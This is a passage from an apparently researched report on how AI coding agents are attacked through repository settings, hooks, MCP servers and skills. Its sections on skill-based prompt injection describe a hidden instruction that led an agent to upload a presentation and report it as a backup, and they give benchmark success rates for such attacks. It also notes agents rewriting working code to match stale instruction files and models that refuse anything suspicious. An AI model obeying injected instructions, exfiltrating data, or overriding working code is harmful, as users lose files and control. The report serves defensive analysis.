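The third flaw exposed the developer's API key, a secret that identifies the account to charge for using the model. Claude Code takes the address of Anthropic's servers from an environment variable, and a project's settings file could change that address. Donenfeld and Vanunu monitored the traffic and found that Claude Code sent several requests before they had answered the trust prompt. The requests appeared to include the names of files in the repository and recent commit messages, and every request contained the full key. An attacker who changed the address to their own server would have received the key even if the developer then declined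 the prompt.

An attacker with a stolen key could also have read or deleted files belonging to the developer's colleagues. Anthropic lets a team store files in a shared workspace, and Donenfeld and Vanunu found that one member's key gave access to everybody's files there.

Anthropic fixed this by holding back all requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852* lists the fix in version 2.0.65. As Check Point describes it, the fix changed when a project's server address takes effect, but a project can still set one. OpenAI's rule is stricter because Codex never accepts a server address from a project.

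### Letting a project help decide whether to trust it

The second finding is the clearest example of the basic mistake. A trust prompt is supposed to determine whether a project's settings take effect, but Claude Code let one of those settings partly determine the outcome. Git's maintainers avoided this mistake in 2022 by making Git ignore a repository's own list of safe directories.

Anthropic made the same mistake at least twice more. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how Claude Code chose its permission mode before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. It read the mode from all its settings files, including the project's, so a project could select the mode that skips permission prompts and Claude Code would skip the trust prompt too. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53, well before it stopped letting projects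 select that mode at all.

The other case involved Git worktrees, a feature that lets one repository have several working folders. Claude Code read a Git file in the folder to help decide whether the developer already trusted that folder. According to OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), Claude Code didn't check the file's contents, so a specially made repository could get past the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.84.

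The redirected key was a slightly different problem. The project's address did not influence the trust decision, but Claude Code used it before that decision was made. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry reports more flaws of this kind, found for the software company Sonar. One project setting names a script that supplies an API key, and Claude Code ran this script before showing the trust prompt. A hook could also run before the prompt appeared.

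Nizry also found that a repository's Git configuration could run a program before Claude Code showed the trust prompt. Claude Code runs Git at startup to learn about the project, and one of the commands it ran used a performance setting that specifies a program to help Git find changed files. A repository's own configuration can set that program. Microsoft and JetBrains had fixed the same flaw in their editors about four years earlier.

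Version 2.0.34 no longer ran that command before the prompt. But version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the prompt, and Nizry found a different combination of Git settings that made one of them start a program. Anthropic fixed this and the two project settings in version 2.0.71, which was out by 16 December 2025. The fix for the redirected key came earlier, in 2.0.65, so it probably reached users before the date Check Point gives.

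The problem came back in September 2026, when Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven command-line agents. Each flaw used a repository's Git configuration. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, reports that in Claude Code the repository's program again ran before the developer had accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it ran before the developer had logged in. OpenAI published three CVEs for the same kind of flaw in Codex, where the program ran outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt.

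Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) points out that this attack works through a ZIP file or shared folder that already contains a `.git` folder, not through a cloned repository. Many people receive projects as ZIP files or shared folders, and it is natural to ask an agent to explain an unfamiliar one.

Anthropic's first fix removed one dangerous command and left others, much as early Unix programs cleaned up one environment variable at a time. It would be simpler to run no Git commands until the developer has answered. The agent would then show the current branch and recent changes a moment later, which seems a minor drawback.

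### A project that moved Codex's settings folder

An environment variable can set the folder where Codex looks for a developer's settings. In mid-2025, Codex also loaded environment variables from a project's `.env` file. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*, found that a project could use this file to point Codex to a settings folder inside the repository. Codex then treated the project's settings as the developer's own and started any MCP servers listed there without asking.

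This is a clear case of CWE-426, because the attacker changed where the program looked. Command-line Codex did not yet have a regular layer for project settings, so the project gained the authority of a file that only the developer was supposed to write. Codex also never requested approval for the servers, so someone could commit a harmless command and replace it with a malicious one after the team had merged the file.

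Check Point reported the flaw on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 20 August in version 0.23.0 by stopping a `.env` file from moving the settings folder into a project. In September, Codex stopped loading project `.env` files automatically, according to *github openai/codex rust-v0.30.0*. The second change is better because it doesn't depend on knowing which variables are dangerous. OpenAI labelled it a breaking change.

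Sources disagree about which version first fixed the flaw. *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), published eight months later by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists version 0.23.0 as vulnerable, but Mill and Vanunu tested that version and found that it blocked the attack.

### Cursor's approval of a name

Cursor asked for approval before it started a project's MCP server for the first time. But Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the approval to the server's name and didn't check whether the server's command had changed.

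Suppose a project lists a server called `docs-search`, which searches the team's documentation. A developer reads its command, sees nothing wrong and approves it. A month later, someone with write access to the repository replaces the command but keeps the name. When the developer fetches the change, Cursor runs the new command without asking, and runs it again each time the developer opens the project.

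Cursor acknowledged in an advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), that an attacker could gain "remote and persistent code execution" by changing a configuration file that the user had already trusted. Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July without mentioning the flaw in the release notes. Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a server's entry, even one extra space, now triggered a new prompt.

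Cursor ended up with the same kind of rule as direnv, in which an approval lapses when the approved content changes. Prompting again when only a space has changed is a little excessive, but the alternative is code that decides which changes are harmless, and an attacker would look for mistakes in that code. The old rule had much the same weakness that dependency confusion exploits, because it identified the server by a name that didn't determine what would run.

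### How Codex came to review hooks

Codex now has the most careful treatment of hooks among the three agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) traces it through three releases:

1. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks and command rules from untrusted projects.
2. Version 0.129.0 began storing a hash of each hook's exact definition. Codex skips a hook until the developer has reviewed that definition.
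3. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

The first step did not protect developers who had already trusted a project and later fetched a hostile change, but the second step covers that case. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that Codex compares each hook with the hash recorded at the last review and marks new or changed hooks for review. Developers can trust or disable them individually.

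Reviewing hooks one at a time also makes them easier to refuse. A developer can leave one hook off and keep using the agent, whereas declining VS Code's trust prompt turns off agents, tasks and debugging together. Installing a plugin doesn't approve its hooks, which need the same review. Codex exempts managed hooks, which an administrator has approved for everyone, and has an option to skip the review for automated jobs that check hooks some other way.

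The hash covers the definition of a hook, meaning the command and when to run it. It doesn't cover the contents of any file that the command uses. For example, a project might have a hook that runs `tools/format.sh` after every edit:

- *On Monday*, a developer reads the hook's definition and the script, finds both harmless, and trusts the hook. Codex stores the definition's hash.
- *On Thursday*, the developer fetches a commit that changes the script. The hook still runs `tools/format.sh`, so its definition and hash are the same as before.
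- *At the next edit*, Codex runs the changed script without asking.

If the commit had changed the hook to run `tools/format2.sh` instead, Codex would have skipped the hook and asked for a review. An attacker therefore has a good reason to leave the hook's definition unchanged.

direnv has the same gap when an approved `.envrc` loads another file. It matters more here because OpenAI's own examples of project hooks run Python scripts stored in the repository, so a developer who copies the recommended pattern leaves most of the code outside the hash. OpenAI could hash the script as well, but the script might load further files, and the interpreter that runs it is a file too. Teams can get more protection by installing the scripts outside the repository, in a folder that contributors can't write to. OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement for managed hooks, with the drawback that the organisation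 has to distribute the scripts itself.

OpenAI has since restricted untrusted projects further. Until 26 August 2026, Codex loaded an untrusted project's AGENTS.md even though it ignored the project's settings (*Codex CLI v0.150.0*, 2026). Version 0.169.0, released on 13 November, changed `codex exec`, the command for running Codex without an interactive session. The command now keeps project configuration and MCP servers off in untrusted directories, even when the user selects a sandbox that allows writing to the project, unless the user explicitly asks to trust the directory (Releasebot, *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

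### Code that ran after the developer agreed

Once Codex had a separate review for hooks, Datadog's researchers looked for project settings that would have the same effect as hooks without that review. On 3 August 2026, they reported that a trusted project in either Codex or Claude Code could run code before the developer typed anything, without a hook, a decision by the model or a prompt to approve a command.

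In Codex, project settings ran code through an MCP server. A trusted project's settings file can list local servers, which Codex starts immediately, so a developer could refuse every hook in a project and still run a stranger's program. Codex can already hash a definition and wait for a review, and it could do the same for local servers. Cursor has had a similar check since version 1.3 and asks for approval again when a server changes.

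Claude Code doesn't review hooks one by one, so a hook would have been enough to run code there. Datadog chose a less obvious method because it reasoned that developers now know to look for hostile hooks and skills. A project's settings can change environment variables, including PATH, the list of directories searched for programs. Claude Code runs Git at startup and finds it by name, so when the project's settings put one of the repository's own directories at the front of PATH, Claude Code ran the repository's program instead of Git.

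The old Unix default search path put the current directory first, with the same result. Here the project set the search path, so the attacker didn't need the victim to have an unsafe one already.

Refusing changes to PATH would stop this attack, but project settings could still change variables that affect Python, Node.js and other programs. Datadog argues that a list of forbidden variables "will always be incomplete", because any program can treat a variable as something to execute. A short list of permitted variables would be safer. Claude Code could also find Git before it applies the project's settings and then run it by its full path, as Go's maintainers did for the C compiler. That would protect the agent's own commands, but not every program the agent later starts.

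Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have responded publicly to Datadog's findings. OpenAI's changes in versions 0.150.0 and 0.169.0 concern untrusted projects, so they don't affect either result. Both companies could reasonably reply that the developer had agreed to trust the project, and both warn people to open only repositories they trust.

Datadog accepts that reading of the prompt and advises developers to treat it like running a project's setup script. It recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment with no passwords or keys. Datadog also sells software that monitors coding agents, so it benefits if people believe that reviewing a project by hand is hopeless. Its two tests still support the narrower claim that checking only the hooks and skills will miss other ways to run code.

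### Hooks and settings in real attacks

In May 2026, attackers published npm packages that contained Claude Code hooks. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026) records three packages from one account, and SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* adds two more from a second account. All five appeared within an hour and imitated real packages, including ones from Microsoft and the database company Supabase. Some contained the full code of the library they imitated.

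Each package carried the same hostile program. An installation command ran it once, when the developer installed the package, and a settings file registered it as a hook that Claude Code would run at the start of each session. According to OSV's record, the program collected environment variables and files from the developer's home directory. Google's security team later linked it to a campaign called IronWorm, which also used stolen GitHub and npm credentials to spread to the victim's repositories and packages.

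The hook may never have run for a developer who started Claude Code at the top of an ordinary project, because the settings file was inside the package's own folder, where SafeDep tells developers to look for it. SafeDep says the file could reach the top of a project if somebody copied it there, but doesn't report that the hostile program did this. If the file did reach the project's settings, it would stay there after the developer removed the package, and the hook would run again in each new session.

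npm 12, which turns off installation commands by default, blocks the first route in these packages but not the second. That gives attackers a reason to use agents' settings more often.

Other campaigns did much the same on a larger scale. *323 npm Packages Compromised in 39 Minutes*, a personal blog post by Pico, reports that a worm used one stolen npm account on 19 May to publish 639 hostile versions of 323 packages, and that it also installed a Claude Code hook. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that another worm, Miasma, set up seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code, to run the same program. A developer who had checked only one tool's settings could still have run the program through another.

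Google's threat intelligence researchers reported a more targeted attack in November 2026. KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) describes how a group that Google links to North Korea attacked cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. The attackers posed as recruiters, sent people to fake meeting pages and asked them to run a script there, supposedly to fix a technical problem. The group then got into the companies' internal repositories and changed the project settings for Claude Code. When a developer checked out one of these repositories and started the agent there, it downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access to the machine.

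The trust prompt probably offered little protection here. These were the companies' own repositories, and many of the developers would have trusted the folders long before the attackers changed anything. An approval tied to the settings' content would have triggered a new warning when the settings changed. Codex would have shown such a warning for an added hook, but not for an added MCP server.

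## Skills with the same name and skills from strangers

A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains instructions for a particular task, and it may also contain scripts. In Claude Code, a skill can also grant itself permissions, so it has some of the powers of both an instruction file and a settings file. Developers write their own skills, get others with the repositories they clone, and download more from public collections, so an agent can easily end up with two skills for the same job, one of them from a stranger.

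### How an agent chooses a skill

When a session starts, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each skill. If the model selects a skill as relevant to the task, it loads the full SKILL.md, then opens the folder's other files when the instructions call for them. Loading skills in stages keeps the context small. According to the implementation guide for Agent Skills, an open standard that many agents follow, listing a skill takes roughly 50 to 100 tokens.

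Most agents let the model choose a skill instead of matching keywords, according to the same guide. The model relies heavily on the description, which the skill's author wrote. In December 2025, Codex's built-in prompt called the description the "primary trigger signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Agent Skills* advises authors to put the main use and trigger words first, because Codex shortens descriptions when the skill list exceeds about 2% of the model's context.

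A skill's author can therefore influence when it runs, much as the publisher of a Python package can influence which package pip installs by choosing a high version number. A description is harder to abuse than a version number because the model compares it with the task, but an attacker can write one that fits many common requests. *Surviving the Router* (2026) treats this as part of the attack. In its tests, one hostile skill targets a group of related tasks and must compete with 2,000 harmless skills to be selected before it can do anything.

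### Two skills called `release-notes`

Suppose a developer has a personal skill called `release-notes` and clones a repository that contains another skill of that name. The result depends on the agent:

| Agent | Which skill the name refers to |
| :- | :- |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | The developer's |
| Codex, April 2026 | Either; Codex keeps both and can list both |
| Gemini CLI, August 2026 | The repository's, and the agent asks before activating it |

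When skills share a name, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* ranks an organisation's first, then personal ones, then the project's. Claude Code's settings work the other way, with the project's file outranking the developer's general preferences. Google's *Managing Agent Skills* and GitLab's *Agent Skills* both put the project's skills first. The guide for the open standard calls this order the "universal convention", though neither Claude Code nor Codex follows it.

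Claude Code's order is safer in a stranger's repository, because a developer who types the name of their own skill gets the one they know. But a team can't replace a member's general `release-notes` skill with one that suits the project, so the member may follow the wrong procedure without noticing.

This order protects only names that the developer already has, as with the dot at the end of PATH. A project's skill overrides a Claude Code built-in of the same name, so a repository can replace Anthropic's `code-review` with its own. Since version 2.1.286, Claude Code has also told the model to run a skill called `verify` or `simplify` before most commits if the developer, the organisation or the project supplies one. Anthropic's own skills of those names don't trigger this. A team can use the feature to enforce its checks, but it also lets a stranger define what `verify` does in their repository.

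Skills in plugins, which are installable bundles of extensions, carry the plugin's name as a prefix. A `release-notes` skill in a plugin called `acme` has the full name `acme:release-notes`, so it can't displace the developer's own `release-notes` skill. According to Anthropic, by October 2026 the short name also worked if no other command was using it. The prefix prevents collisions, but unlike a scope on npm, it doesn't prove who published the plugin.

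These rules apply only when two skills have the same name. If the stranger calls the skill `changelog-writer` instead, the model chooses between the two skills based on their descriptions. Gemini CLI asks the developer for confirmation each time it activates a skill. Claude Code lets developers set a project's skill to run only when they type its name, and Codex lets them disable it, but in both cases they have to know the skill is there.

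### Permissions inside a skill

In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` field can approve tools in advance. Allow rules in a project's settings file take effect only after the developer trusts the folder, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code applies `allowed-tools` even in a non-interactive run in a folder the developer has never trusted. The approval lasts only until the developer's next message, but the field can grant the skill broad access during that time.

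A skill can also contain commands that Claude Code runs before it passes the skill's text to the model. A skill that summarises recent changes might use one to insert the current list of changes. Claude Code checks these commands against the permission rules but never asks the user to approve them.

Claude Code is stricter with skills that it downloads from the developer's account on Anthropic's website, and doesn't run their embedded commands on the developer's machine. Skills from a stranger's repository deserve at least as much caution. Anthropic could hold back both the commands and the approvals until the developer trusts the folder. For now, an organisation can turn off the commands. Since version 2.1.282, its setting for accepting only managed permission rules has also covered `allowed-tools` in project and personal skills.

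### A file made entirely of instructions

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025. Within weeks, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko showed how to attack an agent through one (*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, 2025). They added a line to Anthropic's PowerPoint editing skill telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

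Claude Code asked for permission to run Python commands while editing a slide, and the researchers chose not to be asked again. That approval also covered the script, so Claude Code uploaded the file without another prompt and reported that it had made a backup.

Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions in material that should contain only data, such as an email with an instruction to forward the user's files. Schmotz and colleagues argue that this test is useless for skills, since every line of a skill is supposed to be an instruction. A filter would have to distinguish good instructions from bad ones, and a request to back up a file could be either.

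The argument is sound and applies equally to AGENTS.md, but it rules out only one family of defences. When the researchers tried the same skill on Claude's website, the script failed because the site allowed network connections only to package managers, a limit that doesn't depend on anyone judging the text. The researchers then got around this by having the model include a link containing a password from the presentation in its answer. The password would leak if the user opened the link.

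### Success rates for hostile skills

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 202 attacks paired with tasks, across 23 skills. The plainly harmful attacks, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals, succeeded in a single attempt 8.5% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.9% against Claude Opus 4.5, 18.3% against GPT-5.2 and 68.3% against GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably refuse more of the blatant attacks, as they do when the attack is in an instruction file.

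The other attacks were ambiguous, like the backup. Without a policy, agents carried out between 41% and 79% of them, but it's debatable how many of those were mistakes, since some companies want automatic backups. The researchers therefore also ran each attack with a policy in the system prompt that either permitted or prohibited the action. The attack success rate under a prohibition is the better measure of how often agents fail.

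The attacker's choice of where to put the instruction mattered too. The rows on descriptions average three models:

| Change to the attack | Success before | Success after |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Moving an ambiguous attack from the text into a script | 53.8% | 71.8% |
| Moving a plainly harmful attack into a script | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| Adding a sentence to the description, with no policy | 46.8% | 64.5% |
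| Adding a sentence to the description, with a policy prohibiting the action | 26.1% | 43.7% |

Scripts helped the attacker partly because the models often ran them without reading them. A skill's description enters the system prompt when the session starts, so the attacker's sentence is already there when the task begins. The 2025 paper found no difference between the description and the body, but it was a demonstration with one skill, so the benchmark is better evidence.

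Schmotz and colleagues also asked models to screen skills before use. The models approved 88 to 99% of the unaltered skills and caught most of the altered ones. Many models also rejected altered skills when a policy explicitly permitted the action, so a company relying on them would have to overrule some of their decisions.

More recent models are still vulnerable. *SkillSecurer* (2026), which reviews research on the subject, reports success rates of 34 to 57% in another set of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

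### How many public skills are malicious

Estimates of how many skills are risky depend heavily on how risk is defined. One automated scan flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and a scanner from the networking company Cisco rated 10.7% as critical. Neither checked whether the skills did anything harmful. A skill that reads a password from an environment variable may be stealing it or just using it to log in.

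Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 skills from two public indexes in January 2026, and a first scan flagged 4,287 as suspicious. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, watching for theft, undocumented connections and hidden code. Two reviewers then examined the 762 that triggered an alarm, and counted a skill as malicious only if both reached that conclusion, either independently or after a joint second look. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of all the skills collected.

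Two other scans produced figures of similar size. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covered three marketplaces.

| Scan | Skills examined | Malicious skills found | How the researchers decided |
| :- | -: | -: | :- |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | Observed behaviour, then two reviewers |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | Two reviewers examined the 620 skills that a detector flagged |
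| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 | Human review of a sample of flagged skills; counts only those that hid their purpose |

All three are minimum counts. Liu and colleagues ran each skill for at most a minute at a time. When they reviewed 413 of the candidates they hadn't confirmed, 1.9% were attacks they had missed and another 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired during those runs, so the true number could be much higher.

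An often-quoted vendor figure is far larger. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's count of more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, the registry for an assistant called OpenClaw, or about 20% of the skills there. The count is plausible, because *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from the same registry. But most of those 703 came from a few large campaigns, and the percentage describes one small registry during a surge in uploads. Rotifer, which promotes its own ratings for skills, has since put ClawHub's size at over 38,000 skills, and 800 would be about 2% of that.

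Counts of skills can also overstate the number of attackers. A single attacker, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, produced 54.1% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a copy of ClawHub, but it counted a skill again if someone had republished it under a new name. None of these figures measures how many people installed the skills.

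Most of the malicious skills on ClawHub used familiar methods from hostile software packages, presented as steps in a task. Password theft, for example, was labelled "authentication setup". *MalSkillBench* also describes one called `project-init` that, after a single use, used the agent's own hooks to download and run the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never invoked the skill again.

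### Skill registries and package registries

Package registries developed their protections over many years, and skill registries have begun to copy them. As of late 2026, the coverage is uneven:

| Protection | Packages | Skills |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Verified publishers | Maven Central checks who controls a domain | ClawHub checks that a plugin's scope belongs to the account publishing it |
| Reserved names | npm reserves a scope for its owner | ClawHub does the same for plugins; Claude Code reserves `anthropic-skills` for skills synced from Anthropic's website |
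| Pinned versions | Lockfiles normally record them automatically | GitHub's installer pins a version if the user asks |
| Hashes | Most lockfiles use them to reject altered files | GitHub's installer records one and uses it to detect updates |

According to OpenClaw's publishing documentation, only the `@openclaw` account can publish a ClawHub plugin named `@openclaw/dronzer`. OpenClaw says elsewhere that ClawHub also rejects topic labels such as "official" and "verified", so publishers can't use them to give themselves a badge. According to Rotifer, ClawHub's own "Verified" badge means that the author is real, not that the code is safe. In January 2026, the two indexes that Liu and colleagues studied listed skills found on GitHub with no central vetting.

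GitHub (2026) launched its skill installer, `gh skill`, in April as a public preview for Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and other agents. Users can pin a skill to a release or an exact commit, and publishers can make their releases unchangeable. GitHub doesn't verify the skills and advises users to inspect them before installing. If the user doesn't name a version, the installer takes the latest release, or the newest code if there is no release, according to the manual page that Arch Linux publishes.

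The installer writes the source and hash into SKILL.md, so the record stays with the skill when somebody copies it to another project. But anyone who alters the copy can also alter the record. A lockfile kept apart from the skill would be harder to falsify.

A shared format may make some of this easier to standardise. In August 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others published Agent Plugins 1.0, which lets one package of skills and MCP servers work in several agents (GitHub, *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, 2026). Agent Plugins' *Plugin manifest* lists an optional version field but no field for a hash or signature. Forkast reports that the group postponed signature checks and permissions to later versions. Until then, the Agentic AI Foundation leaves trust decisions to publishers, systems that track a package's origin, and each agent's own policy.

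Registries also scan uploaded skills. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub reviews each release with its own audit system and adds results from VirusTotal. *MalSkills* still found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks. In a benchmark described in *SkillSecurer*, scanners using fixed rules caught only 21 to 35% of attacks that worked by manipulating the agent, while detectors based on language models caught up to 98%. Those detectors may catch fewer real attacks, because a model generated the benchmark's attacks from a fixed collection of techniques, while a real attacker can keep rewriting a skill until it passes.

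## Training models to rank the sources of instructions

When a harness joins several instruction files into one text, only the model can decide which of two contradictory sentences to follow. AI companies try to make that choice predictable by training models to rank instructions by source. Wallace and other OpenAI researchers introduced this idea in 2024 as the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI has since added a level to the hierarchy and published new training data, and the newer results have superseded those of the 2024 paper.

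### How a model should settle a conflict

The harness sends the model a list of messages, each labelled with a role. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2024 order of priority as system, then user, then tool messages. Tool messages hold results such as the text of a web page. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages. A "developer" here is someone who builds an application on a model, so a programmer using Codex counts as a user.

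Guo and colleagues also define the rule formally. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the set of responses that all the higher roles allow, and let $C_i$ be the set that satisfies the next role down. Then:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if at least one response is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model should therefore obey a lower role whenever it can do so without disobeying a higher one. Suppose a developer message requires four-space indentation and the user asks for a bug fix. The model can do both. If the user also asks for two-space indentation, that request conflicts with the developer's rule, so the model should fix the bug and use four spaces.

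The model doesn't compute these sets. The formula describes the behaviour that training rewards, and a trained model can still depart from it.

### Files and tool outputs in the Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants from its models in a document called the Model Spec. The edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has these levels of authority, highest first:

| Level | What belongs to it |
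| :- | :- |
| Root | Rules in the Spec that nobody can override |
| System | OpenAI's other rules, including its system messages |
| Developer | Messages from whoever built the application, and some defaults |
| User | Messages from the person using it, and some defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, attachments and the model's own earlier messages |

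If two messages at the same level conflict, the later one wins. OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-level text change how it interprets higher-level rules, even if the text contains an order to ignore all previous instructions.

When an agent opens a file, the contents arrive as tool output and have no authority by default. But users can delegate authority to a file, sometimes without mentioning the file. If a user asks for a new feature, for example, OpenAI expects the model to follow relevant instructions in AGENTS.md, README files and code comments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list this implicit delegation among the clarifications in the October 2025 edition.

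Delegated instructions leave a lot to the model's judgement. It should ignore any that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user first. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells the model to follow a company wiki page, which turns out to contain an instruction to disable two-factor authentication.

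OpenAI also advises the model that an AGENTS.md file in the current directory is probably more trustworthy than a text file in a downloads folder. That advice is reasonable in a team's own project, but a stranger may have written the AGENTS.md in a fresh clone, a weakness that Git's ownership check shared.

OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still work within boundaries set by OpenAI, and users within those set by developers. The edition also has an updated account of how to resolve conflicts and a section on using memories and earlier conversations to work out what people want. Mowshowitz (2026),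 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an older edition and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users can all give Claude instructions, and Claude should generally trust them in that order. Claude should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information.

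### Instruction files arrive as user messages

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex both put the text of instruction files into a user message. Before the text, Claude Code tells the model that the instructions override default behaviour and that it must follow them exactly. Codex adds a heading with the project's path, and a tag that labels the text as instructions.

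The role therefore shows who delivered the text, not who wrote it, so a stranger's AGENTS.md gets the same label as the user's request. OpenAI's definition allows this, since it describes the user role as both input from users and "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

The hierarchy doesn't rank the file and the person typing against each other, so when they disagree, OpenAI's rules give priority to the later message. That is normally the person's request, which comes after the files, and this result matches the published AGENTS.md convention. But an instruction file that the harness loaded after the request would override it. The rule also doesn't settle conflicts between a user's personal file and the project's file, because both agents put those in the same message.

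OpenAI's rule that a text's own arguments can't raise its rank doesn't help much here either. The rule protects higher levels from lower ones, and an instruction file in a user message is at the same level as the request. The AGENTS.md in NVIDIA's test, which included a claim of absolute authority over the user's requests, would have had the same rank as those requests.

OpenAI says that text in XML or quotation marks has no authority by default, whatever message it appears in. Read strictly, this rule might apply to AGENTS.md because of Codex's tag, leaving the file with only the authority that the user delegates. That would be safer, but the tag also labels the text as instructions, so the model gets conflicting signals about how to treat it.

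### A test of files against requests

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle contradictory rules from different parts of a coding agent's context: the system prompt, a project file, the user's request, and the descriptions of tools and skills. They swapped the rules between places so that a model's preference for one rule wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for its location. Of 916 runs on nine older models, 889 had a clear winner.

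System prompts, project files and user requests tied for first place, with a mean rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78, and skill descriptions came last at 4.56. The user's request had no overall advantage over the project file, even though it came later in the context. The system prompt had no overall advantage over either, although hierarchy training is meant to give it one.

This was a small pilot with four artificial pairs of rules, and only six of the nine models individually gave the same order. Newer models may do better. But it is the most direct evidence available on how models rank repository files against user requests, and it gives users little reason to assume that their requests will override the files. It also casts some doubt on whether users can get around the problem by adding a personal rule to Claude Code's system prompt from the command line.

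Models also break rules that nothing contradicts. In the main part of the study, Huang and colleagues gave 12 newer models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, following 85.9% of the rules that the researchers could score. Some of that success was coincidence, because a model may do what a rule requires without being told. Opus 4.7 followed 78.6% of the rules that went against the models' usual behaviour, and every other model also did worse on these rules than overall.

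These percentages are approximate. A language model helped judge 86.8% of the results, and in a small check with a different judge, only 62.1% of the verdicts matched. But even on a generous reading, there is a large gap between a rule in an instruction file and one that the harness enforces.

### Instruction files that contradict the code

Xu and Wu tested another kind of conflict, between an instruction file and the project's existing code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the code consistently used another. For example, a file might require `print` for progress messages when every module used a logging library. They tested 16 kinds of convention, each in both directions so that a model's own preferences wouldn't affect the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

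The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In another 20 runs, Codex changed working code to match the file, which broke the project's tests 17 times.

Xu and Wu attribute this to hierarchy training, since the file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, for instance by sending the same code in a user message. The agents may instead have followed the only explicit instruction they had about conventions.

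The researchers then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file and repeated the runs. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to report any inconsistencies.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Claude Code's choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex's choices that followed the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
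| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

The personal file comes before the project's file in the same message, so the sentence had neither a higher role nor a later position. It worked because it contained a rule for this disagreement. Anyone who wants one source to win should therefore say so explicitly instead of relying on file order.

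However, a rule like this works no matter who writes it. The project files in the experiment were out of date but contained no competing claim to precedence. A hostile file could include one, and the experiment doesn't show which claim the model would then accept.

### OpenAI's newer training data

Training a model to respect the hierarchy is difficult for several reasons. If a task is hard, the model may fail because it can't do the task, not because it ranked the instructions wrongly. If another model grades the answers, the model in training may learn to fool the grader. It may also learn to refuse everything that looks suspicious, which protects a secret password but makes the model useless for ordinary questions about passwords.

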